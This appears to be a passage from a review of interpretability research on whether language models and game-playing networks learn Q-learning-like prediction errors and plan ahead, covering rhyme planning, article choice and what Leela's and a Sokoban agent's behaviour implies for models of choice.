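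The researchers then used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that describe a layer's activations using features, few of which are active at once. One feature tended to follow the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the new and old estimates in the Q-learning update. Setting this feature to zero made Llama perform worse and choose less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature least related to the error did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's.

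In another task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5 × 5 grid. Turning off four similar features made its predictions worse, while turning off unrelated ones had little effect. Llama also had related features in a task with no rewards, where it saw a walk through a network of named points. Some of its features closely followed the successor representation, a record of the states an agent can expect to visit.

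The feature in the first task had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The feature could partly reflect surprise of any kind. Demircan and colleagues did not compare Llama's choices with those of a planner, which would often make the same choices as a trained Q-learner in a task this simple. Their interventions show that Llama uses something like a prediction error, but do not rule out planning.

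### Planning ahead within a text

When a language model writes, each token is an action that limits what can sensibly follow. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning within a text. The first, *forward planning*, requires the model to have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The second, *backward planning*, requires the same representation to cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for the later one.

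A model given "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs some information about the next noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest was right more than 80% of the time when "an" was needed. Turning off features for the planned noun made "an" less likely where it was correct. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in mid-sized models that often got the article wrong. The models therefore plan in this sense, but only about one word ahead.

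Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that a feature for "rabbit" was active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it wrote a line ending in that word. Changing the feature changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen-3 models. When they changed features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models used a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not suit the new sound any better than the original words had.

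Their analysis of the network suggests that the 14-billion-parameter model starts the second line with little preparation. Near the end of the line, it retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line and finds a word that fits, so it can complete the couplet without planning the whole line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the rhyme word from activity at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appeared. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

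Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B used the new rhyme in up to 63% of its completions, and changing just five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) produced most of this effect. The largest Qwen and Llama models almost never used the new rhyme, although the probes had worked on them too. These models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. According to Ma and Rui, steering experiments in *What's the plan?* (2026) similarly showed that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters relied on that word.

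The estimate for Gemma is imprecise (95% interval 48% to 78%) because it rests on only five pairs of prompts. It also concerns where the model gets the rhyme, not whether it chooses the rest of the line to prepare for it. Ma and Rui do not know why only this model uses the information at the line break. Size alone can't be the reason, because the largest Llama model has 70 billion parameters and doesn't use it.

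The task also affects how far ahead a model's activity carries information about its output. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that, before they began writing, models generating text from a formal grammar had information mainly about the next few tokens, while in a path-finding task the information extended much further. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that signals of future tokens in Llama and Qwen weakened sharply with distance but grew stronger as the models' own output accumulated. A model that increasingly follows its earlier choices could produce this pattern without planning from the start. Both results are correlations, so they don't establish that the models use the information.

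### Consequences for models of choice

These networks combine learned responses with a short internal search, and a model that includes only one of the two can't explain some of their behavior. The Sokoban agent improves when it has more time with an unchanged board, which wouldn't happen if it only looked up stored values. Pure planning also can't explain why Leela's network finds a winning move and then chooses another.

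Daw and colleagues modeled people's choices with a weighted average of stored and planned values. A single weight would describe Leela's network badly, because the last layers override its look-ahead in some positions and not in others. In the set of 10,000 puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that 57% of the forgotten puzzles, which the network solved in an earlier layer but not in its final output, involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. If Cruz's results are right, a model with a fixed number of steps of foresight would also describe the network badly.

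Noisy choice doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles either. In agent quantal response equilibrium, players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. But Leela's network gives up forced checkmates, and its mistakes depend heavily on the kind of move required. Fitting a precision parameter to these choices would treat a systematic preference for safe moves as random error.

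The usual test for planning is to change something and see whether the agent adapts, but the same network may also pass or fail depending on what changes. Bush and colleagues show examples of the Sokoban agent revising its plan when walls appear or disappear, as a planner would. But its weights make it always start paths at the targets, so if boxes on targets stopped earning rewards, it would probably keep pushing them there until it had more training, as an agent with outdated stored values would.
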